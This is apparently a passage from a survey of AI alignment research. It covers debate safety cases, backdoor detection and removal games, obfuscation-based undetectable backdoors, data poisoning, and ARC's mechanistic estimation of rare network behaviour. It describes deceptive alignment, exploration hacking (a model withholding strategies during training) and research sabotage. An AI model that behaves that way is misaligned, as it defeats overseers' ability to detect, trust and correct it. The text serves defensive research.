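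The researchers also prove a matching lower bound. If every step of the best available argument has sensitivity ρ, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can reliably detect a false answer with fewer than about ρ^*d* questions to it, counting both Bob's and the judge's. This makes precise what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that a large argument deserves trust only when random checking would probably expose its flaws. For arguments in the bottom rows of the table, better debate rules won't help. Reliable detection would require more information about how people judge, or a way to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

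According to Li and colleagues, another 2026 paper, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, needs only one prover if errors in a small fraction of the human answers do not change the result. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem the original form of debate can decide, the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits of a debate on a question of length *n*. This result does not address obfuscation, because the original form assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

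### What the proofs leave to experiment

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what else a developer would need to show. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They want to argue that it won't sabotage the research. The debate theorem is one part of the argument, and several others depend on evidence:

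- **Training finds near-optimal play.** The proofs describe what happens at or near an equilibrium. The evidence that gradient descent gets there is weak. The sketch cites a result that computers can quickly find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, which debate between language models is not.
- **The models don't hold back.** A model might avoid trying some winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that would reveal something he is hiding. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees here.
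- **Human judges don't share a bias.** Random mistakes average out over training, but a mistake that most judges make would teach both models to exploit it.
- **The truth has a stable argument.** The sketch left the evidence for stability blank. It also notes that good taste in research may be hard to defend step by step.
- **A few errors do little harm.** The sketch relies on the low-stakes setting described in the previous section, with debate as the source of rewards.

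The low-stakes setting is harder to rely on when the rewards are imperfect, because the bound gains a term equal to the product of the largest harm from one decision, the error rate, and the number of decisions. If a bad purchase costs at most $100 and 1% of decisions are wrong, the average loss can stay at $1 per purchase however long training continues.

Buhl and colleagues therefore count bad actions instead. If the AI takes 10,000 actions in a run and its error rate is 0.1%, it makes about ten bad ones, so sabotage that needs a hundred is very unlikely. They assume that the AI will use each error as harmfully as it can, so they don't need to know its goals. But the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, or if a single action could be disastrous. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

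Experiments so far have mostly tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. In the 2018 paper, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. Debate raised its accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. In later studies, people or language models judged questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. These studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate, and many of the judges' errors in consultancy with human participants came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence.

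These results don't test the theorems directly, because the judge in the theorems lacks computing power, and quoting the right passage doesn't help with that. Mathematics and coding problems come closer, but earlier work found smaller gains over consultancy on them, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). That paper tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on problems with checkable answers. Its title reports that it does, but the paper calls this only a narrow prerequisite for the safety-case argument. As of 2025, most experiments had also used debates with few levels, whereas the effect of an unstable argument multiplies with every level.

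## Detecting backdoors in an arbitrary function

Debate and amplification train a model on what it does while somebody is judging it. A model that behaves well until it sees a rare signal would earn the same rewards as an honest one. In what alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, a model works out what its training rewards, behaves accordingly, and changes its behaviour when it finds clues that training is over. For example, a purchasing AI might approve only honest invoices until it sees one dated later than anything in its training data.

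Nobody has precisely defined a deceptively aligned model, so ARC studied backdoors as a stand-in that is easier to define. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on rare trigger inputs. For example, someone who tampers with the purchasing AI could make it approve any invoice with a certain reference number. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original model stands for a reliably cooperative one, the tampered model for a deceptively aligned one, and the reference number for the late date.

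The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is weakest in how the bad model arises. An attacker inserts a backdoor on purpose, whereas ordinary training would have to produce a deceptively aligned model without anyone intending it. Using backdoors to study deceptive alignment therefore treats training as if it were an attacker. ARC accepts this as a worst-case assumption, but it is then hard to decide what limits to place on the attacker. An attacker with no limits always beats the defender, and any particular limit may not match what training does.

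### The game

Cryptographers proved in 2022 that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient examination of the finished model will reveal. But developers don't have to find a backdoor in advance if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this easier task into a game about a class of functions that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1:

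1. The attacker chooses how often each input occurs and picks an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from those inputs determines the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, and the inputs on which the two functions differ may make up at most a share ε of all the inputs that occur.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender sees the function's full code, can run it on more random inputs, and must accept or reject.

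The defender wins by accepting *f* or rejecting *f*\*, or if the attacker broke the rule about ε. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. Like Christiano's original goal, this definition requires one method for all cases. It doesn't mention learning or neural networks.

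The attacker has to commit to *f* before the trigger is known. To see why, consider a class of locks that each open to exactly one of the million six-digit codes, with all codes equally likely. Suppose the original lock opens to 123456 and the trigger is 808017. The backdoored lock must open to 808017 instead, so the two locks differ on two codes in a million. A defender who is given one of the locks and the trigger, and rejects the lock whenever the trigger opens it, will be wrong about once in a million games.

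If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original lock, that lock could open to 808017 and the backdoored one to some other random code. In both cases the defender would get a lock and a random code that almost certainly doesn't open it, and could only guess whether the lock was backdoored.

### How rare a backdoor has to be

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The locks have a VC dimension of 1. For any one code, some lock opens to it and some lock doesn't, but for any two codes, the pattern in which both open the lock never occurs.

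Let *d* be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy wins with a probability between 1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, with ½ replacing any bound that falls below it, because the defender can always win half the time by guessing. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

A small class shows where the upper limit comes from. Suppose a model approves or refuses each of 11 kinds of request, and the class contains all 2,048 ways of doing so, which gives it a VC dimension of 11. The attacker makes ten of the kinds rare, each with frequency ε, and chooses at random, with equal probability, whether the original model approves or refuses each one. If the trigger is a rare request, the attacker reverses the decision on it. Because the original decision was random, the reversed one is equally likely to have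 been the original, so the defender can only guess. Rare requests come up in a fraction 10ε of games and half of the guesses are wrong, so the defender wins with probability at most 1 − 5ε.

For the lower limit, the defender tries to work out what the original function would have output:

1. Run the given function on a small random sample of inputs, about 1/(5ε) of them.
2. Use a learning method to predict, from this sample alone, the output on the input in question.
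3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

The backdoored function differs from the original on so few inputs that at least four in five samples contain none of them, and the learner then sees only the original's behaviour. A larger sample would make the predictions better but would also be more likely to include a changed input. For the class with 11 kinds of request, the two limits are:

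| Share of inputs the backdoor may change (ε) | No defender wins more often than | Learning and voting wins at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 50% (guessing) |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 50% (guessing) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 98.4% |

According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. In a network with ten billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in ten billion. ARC thinks a deceptively aligned model would probably meet this condition. If developers use more training data for larger networks, a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would correct it.

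But ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work on a deceptively aligned model. It trains new models on the suspicious model's outputs, and a similar training process produced the deception. It also relies on the trigger being chosen at random, while a deceptively aligned model would use its own reasoning to decide when to misbehave. Another strategy in the paper does almost as well by picking a random function close to the given one, with closer functions more likely. ARC has a similar worry about this strategy, because many ways of preferring "normal" functions might also favour deceptive ones.

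### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, who must win only when ε is below some polynomially small bound.

Any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm, given random labelled examples, almost always finds a rule that is right on almost all inputs, whichever function in the class produced the labels. This is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The defender uses the learning algorithm in the strategy above. For a 99% chance of winning, the published proof uses 922 votes, each of which requires training another model.

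Defence is also possible for some classes of functions that can't be learned efficiently. One example is a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from examples. But any backdoored function in the class would differ from the original on more inputs than the attacker is allowed, so the defender can always accept. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a model where programs can consult a shared source of random bits, and conjecture that it also holds without one.

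Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree checks before reaching a leaf, and reject the input if there are too many.

If trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than one input in ten billion, a defender can win at least 99% of the time by rejecting any input whose path has 17 or more checks. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 131,072, so a random input has less than a 1% chance of reaching any such leaf. The trigger's path through the original tree therefore almost certainly has 16 checks or fewer. If its path through the backdoored tree were also that short, at least one input in 4.3 billion would follow both paths. The two trees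 would differ on all of those inputs, which is more than the attacker may change, so the path through the backdoored tree must be longer.

This defence runs the tree once and trains nothing. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They think mechanistic defences might work better than learning against deceptive alignment, since such defences might spot the step in which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. But they have few examples of these defences. For formulas built from AND and OR, one might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check, because on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, but the defender would have to know which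 form to use.

### What obfuscation rules out

The attacker wins if the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can compute essentially anything a neural network can. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size always give the same output, such as programs that compute (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1, no efficient test can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions.

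The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function, a program with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the version used here, the attacker can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else but provides no clue to the output at that input. Christiano and colleagues compare three scrambled programs:

1. The original function computes the pseudorandom function with the full key.
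2. An intermediate program uses a key punctured at the trigger and has the correct output for the trigger written into it.
3. The backdoored function is the same as the intermediate program, but with the opposite output written in.

The original and intermediate programs always give the same output, so scrambling makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ in a single bit, and the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the full code and the trigger.

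The backdoor changes the function's output on only one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win by learning and voting. The code contains enough information to detect the trigger, but no fast method can extract it if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Inspecting a network's finished weights may therefore fail in the worst case. Under the same assumptions, no efficient detector works for every network, however well it does on the networks that developers actually train.

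The theorem doesn't show that training produces networks like this, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to arrive at their construction. They find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot read most of what such networks compute. But a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could compute the original function's output and compare it with the network's. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, took this as a reason to watch a model during training, which the next section covers.

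### Backdoors that come from training data

Obfuscation helps an attacker who can write the function directly, but many real attackers can only poison the training data by adding bad examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a poisoning attacker cannot hide the trigger rule if the rule affects training only through the examples' labels. If training can pick up the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it.

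Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the trigger rule secret. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both performed at chance, and the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

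The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko also generated these from the backdoored model with an existing search tool. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but with ten strings most runs failed. Getting examples would be harder still for a deceptively aligned model, because it would misbehave only on inputs that never came up in training.

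### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) aim to remove backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 20 and 30, the method picks a random number, say 57. It uses the program to compute 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73 (after wrapping around), and then 77 + 73 = 50. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers gives the right sum. A backdoor on the question "20 + 30" has almost no effect, because the method rarely runs the program on that question.

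For a model that predicts a number, the procedure picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question. It extends a straight line through the model's predictions at those points to estimate the right answer at the input, then repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is a typical input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs is probably accurate there, whatever the attacker did to the input in question. However, extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, getting within 1 of the right answer requires a model that is usually within 0.0005.

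The guarantees depend on these assumptions:

- **The truth has a known, simple form.** The correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up of a few strong patterns in the input bits, such as a shallow decision tree.
- **Inputs follow a known distribution.** In the main results, every input is equally likely.
- **The model is accurate on average.** The defender can check this with a modest number of correctly labelled examples.
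- **The attacker controls only the model and the input in question.** The attacker cannot change the truth or how often inputs occur.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works against backdoors that no one can detect. Its attacker is in some ways stronger than the one in the detection game and in some ways weaker:

| | Detection game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
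| Who chooses the correct function | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the input to be judged | chance | the attacker |
| What the defender can use | the full code | the model's outputs, sometimes with labelled examples |
| What the defender must achieve | recognise the trigger | get an output that the attacker could barely influence |

The first assumption excludes most uses of language models, because nobody knows a simple formula for whether an invoice is fraudulent or a research plan is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

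Practical removal methods don't need a formula for the truth, but they make other assumptions. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a language model's weights to remove a backdoor, but only after somebody has identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into the text. Other methods retrain the model on clean data, and their success depends heavily on the details. *TARE* (2026) tested one that retrains a model to imitate a cleaned-up copy of itself. At first, it removed the backdoor in none of 14 cases, because the paper's own cleaning had left the backdoor in the copy. With a properly cleaned copy, it worked in 13 of the 14.

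## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

A developer who runs the purchasing AI on a million random invoices and finds no fraudulent approvals can conclude only that the true rate is probably below three in a million. The AI could still approve thousands of fraudulent invoices among its next billion. If none of the million was dated 2032, the test also gives no information about how the AI will behave that year. ARC's main project since 2025 has been to estimate such rates from a network's weights. It looks for mechanistic estimators, which predict a model's behaviour by working through its calculations, without assuming that unseen cases resemble tested ones.

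### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

The project grew out of ELK. In late 2022 ARC proposed that developers look for an explanation of why the vault's predicted videos show a diamond in the cases that people can check. The explanation is presumably that there is a diamond in the room. If a new plan also produces a video of a diamond, but this explanation doesn't account for the video, developers would treat the plan as suspect. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. An explanation could also help estimate how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in testing, which is called low-probability estimation.

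Both uses need a precise notion of explanation. Proof is precise, but ARC considers it too strict for large networks. Mathematicians often argue convincingly without proof, and in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general framework for such heuristic arguments. Their main example was the presumption of independence, or treating two events as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

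Some primes, such as 11 and 13, are two apart. A number near *n* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *n*. If the two numbers in a pair were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 such pairs below a million, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low mainly because if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, which doubles the chance that both are prime. Divisibility by 3 then reduces the chance by a quarter, and larger primes have smaller effects. With all these corrections the estimate is 8,248. It grows without bound as the limit rises, so mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it.

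The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan assumes the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something happens that a heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. ARC says the plan's starting point was a paper in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks why mathematicians sometimes believe statements that nobody has proved.

ARC's 2025 version of the principle concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose input can always be worked out from the output. In a circuit with 30 wires, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. ARC conjectured that every circuit for which none does has a short explanation for this property. Formally,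 some fast checking program accepts every such circuit when given the right advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The program doesn't have to prove that a circuit has the property.

### Matching random sampling

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC's next formulation made experiments easier by giving explanations a numerical test.

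ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a scheme for preventing catastrophes. Developers build a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other, then search for inputs that set it off and train the model to set it off less often. This requires an estimate of how often the detector goes off, and random sampling is impractical if catastrophes are rare. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions hold together, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, the detector goes off at a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this rate, while estimating each condition separately would take about three million.

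The matching sampling principle, in its average-case form, holds that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling on networks with random weights, using the same amount of computation. The stronger form covers all weights, but it gives the estimator some help. Let *M* be the architecture, θ the weights and π an explanation that may be about as long as the weights. For every *M* there is an estimator *G*, such that for every θ there is a π, such that for every error level ε:

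E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_*c*[Var_*x* *M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]

The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with that many runs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 random runs. The input has two parts because in ARC's first version, π could simply contain the answer. Now the estimator has to work for a random context *c*, and π isn't long enough to list the answers for every context.

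ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling, because some networks have no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on ten input bits, and its 1,024 possible outputs follow no pattern. An estimator that has time to check 512 of them will do only slightly better than 512 random runs. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

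### What makes an estimate mechanistic

Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise conjecture. Michael Winer of ARC (2026) explains the idea with an example. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average value.

A sampling estimator checks *m* random numbers and divides the sum of their values by *m*. Winer's mechanistic estimator divides the same sum by 2³⁰. It assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value gives no information about another's. Each value it checks therefore corrects the estimate for that number alone, and the unchecked numbers still count as zero.

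Suppose *m* is 1,000 and the values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size, so sampling is about a thousand times further off than the mechanistic estimate. But if the values had a hidden bias, the mechanistic estimator would miss it even after checking a thousand of them. ARC claims that any such bias would have an explanation, which somebody could give to the estimator as advice.

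This rule matters for deceptive models, which could behave well on a hundred sampled inputs to make us conclude that they behave well in general. Winer also applies the rule to every component, so an estimator may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on a hundred examples. It may check randomly chosen cases, as long as it draws no conclusion from them about the others.

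### Cumulant propagation on a small network

ARC's most successful estimator so far follows the distribution of values through a network one layer at a time. It describes each distribution by summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulant is the mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

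Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, two neurons in its first layer and one in its second. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The method estimates the average output like this:

1. **Inputs.** *x* and *y* are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. **First weights.** The two totals are *A* = 3*x* + 4*y* and *B* = 5*x*. Each has a variance of 25, and their covariance is 3 × 5 = 15.
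3. **First ReLU.** Removing the negative values gives each neuron a mean of 1.99 and a variance of 8.52. The new covariance is a series in powers of the old one, whose first non-zero terms are 3.75, 0.72 and 0.02, so it is about 4.49.
4. **Second weights.** The last neuron subtracts one result from the other. The difference has mean 0 and variance 8.52 + 8.52 − 2 × 4.49 = 8.06.
5. **Second ReLU.** The method treats the difference as a Gaussian. The average of its positive part is then √(8.06/2π), or 1.13.

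The exact answer is 0.89. The estimate of 1.13 is off because its last step treats the difference as Gaussian, when in fact the difference is zero whenever *A* and *B* are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant, which measures this kind of departure, lowers the estimate to 1.03. Averaging about 165 random runs typically gives an error of this size, compared with about 56 runs for the error in 1.13.

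Wide layers make the method much more accurate. When a neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related numbers, the total is nearly Gaussian, so the neglected cumulants matter less. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of layers like these, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. If the layers have width *n* and the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n^K*.

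They had to treat variances separately to achieve this. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√*n*, so the later terms of the series in step 3 quickly become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so cutting off its series leaves an error that doesn't shrink either. When the team removed their corrections for this, widening the network no longer improved the estimate.

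### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth and width *n*, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so at width 256 the algorithm is theoretically 256 times faster, up to constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU and applies only to fairly small errors. The result also holds only on average over random weights, so the algorithm could do worse on a particular network.

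They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion random runs to find the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which goes to minor calculations in the team's current code. The team expects better programming to fix this.

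The mechanistic estimate's advantage was larger for rare events, which matter most for safety. The team had a network output 1 only if its last total exceeded 3, and varied how rare this was. The mechanistic estimate used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero when the event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, but the mechanistic estimate was within 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

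These networks compute nothing useful. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier study of rare outputs from trained transformers with one to four layers. In that study, methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated ways of choosing test inputs.

In 2026 ARC and the contest company AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates of random networks' behaviour. ARC allowed any method, though it strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid running the network on sample inputs. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entrant, skye_nygaard, ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling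 on the public test networks (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026).

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to help methods like cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods depends on depth divided by width, which the change reduces from 1/8 to 1/64. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026. A win for cumulant methods would support the theory for wide networks but would not overturn the Phase 1 result for deep ones.

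### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Training selects weights that a random draw would almost never produce, which can make cumulant propagation fail. ARC examined networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the final weights. It didn't expect the method to work on them because the method drops high-order cumulants, which may be the largest. In ARC's alternative, the explanation includes a table of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial. By late 2025 ARC knew how to write the table but could not yet do the necessary sums efficiently in every case.

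ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest:

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Does a mechanistic estimate match sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes, far better |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

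For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six wedge-shaped regions and worked out the output in each. In two of the regions, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the line between the network's two answers. The resulting sliver contains 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

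This approach fails for bigger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what several neurons do. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used these findings to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC still couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling can, and would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. Language models, which have billions of weights, do the same task easily.

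### Advice gathered during training

*My research methodology* required a method to work for every plausible model. ARC now wants to meet this requirement by recording a network's structure while training creates it. It no longer tries to do so from the finished weights alone, because no efficient inspection may be able to find the structure of an obfuscated network.

ARC calls the resulting statement "train and explain". For every training algorithm *T*, there should be an explaining algorithm *E* that receives the same random choices as *T* and takes at most a constant factor longer. *E* builds the explanation while *T* adjusts the weights. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over the random choices.

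This still requires the method to work with any training algorithm, but no longer guarantees that it works for every model that training might produce. If training goes wrong once in a million runs, the estimator could fail on that run and still do well on average. ARC also accepts a higher cost than Christiano's definition of "competitive" allowed. It regards doubling the cost of training, by spending as much again on an explanation, as a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

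Explanations don't have to be checkable. Suppose *T* tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. *E* can record that this happened, but it can't give the estimator a short proof of it. ARC thinks the estimator should accept *E*'s explanation without proof, since developers run both.

It is unclear what an explanation of a trained network would look like. One of Winer's candidates is a series of programs that generate the network, each longer than the last but quicker to run. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, the shortest program would contain only the rules, the training algorithm and the random seed. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

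The scheme also requires *E* to be present from the start of training. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to early 2025, pointed out that an AI company may build new products on a model it trained years before. He thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

### Two bets about explanations

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and wrote that its plan rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, physicists will eventually find out why, and their calculations will agree with the simulation. He thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, though nobody can currently predict by analysis how often a language model will solve a given kind of maths problem.

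The riskier assumption is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. For a neural network, this means that searching for an explanation should take about as much computation as training. Christiano's evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, but he still thinks the assumption is less than 50% likely to be true. The evidence is indirect, because mathematicians can choose problems that look manageable, while an algorithm that searches for explanations has to explain whatever gradient descent finds.

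Matolcsi doubts even the bet that explanations exist. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC must therefore hold that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Either is possible, but this reply makes the principle hard to refute with any single example.

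### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they do. An explanation of the model's behaviour therefore has to assume some facts like this. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to can't reveal deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities an explanation may assume.

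Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It used to allow unexplained facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, even in purely computational systems. Now it aims to explain everything in such a system, and takes facts for granted only if they come from outside data. It prefers the simplest such facts that account for the data. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

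Winer gives another reason for treating data differently. Gradient descent has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world in this way. Developers can learn how often people ask for homework help by sampling, as long as they don't judge the model by sampling too. These replies make the distinction between data and model much clearer than it was in ARC's work in 2025, but it is untested. Christiano expects to test it fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do beyond the smallest examples.

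Matolcsi also asked how a search for explanations would divide its limited computing budget, a problem he called capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The search might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the model that plans deception. Restricting the search to things the model knows would help only if somebody could define what a model knows, a difficulty ELK also ran into.

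Christiano answers that nobody has to choose what to explain. ARC now wants a single explanation, about as long as the list of weights, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The explanation can leave out minor details because the estimator can work them out when a question requires them. Someone must still choose which facts about the outside world to include, and Christiano proposes including whatever is needed to predict the model's training score. He concedes that these changes make the plan look much more ambitious. They remove Matolcsi's problem only if a complete account of a network's structure is feasible, which is the riskier of the two bets.

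### Detecting the wrong reasons

The change of plan doesn't fix anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to ELK. Matolcsi objected that explanations of a world full of agents have to mention goals. For example, people expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and want to stock the shelves. If an explanation of the vault may say that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it accounts equally well for guarding the diamond and for faking the video. But an explanation that never mentions goals would be impossibly long. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to guard the vault. Christiano agreed that this would be dangerous, and said that ARC makes no promise about the systems an aligned AI builds.

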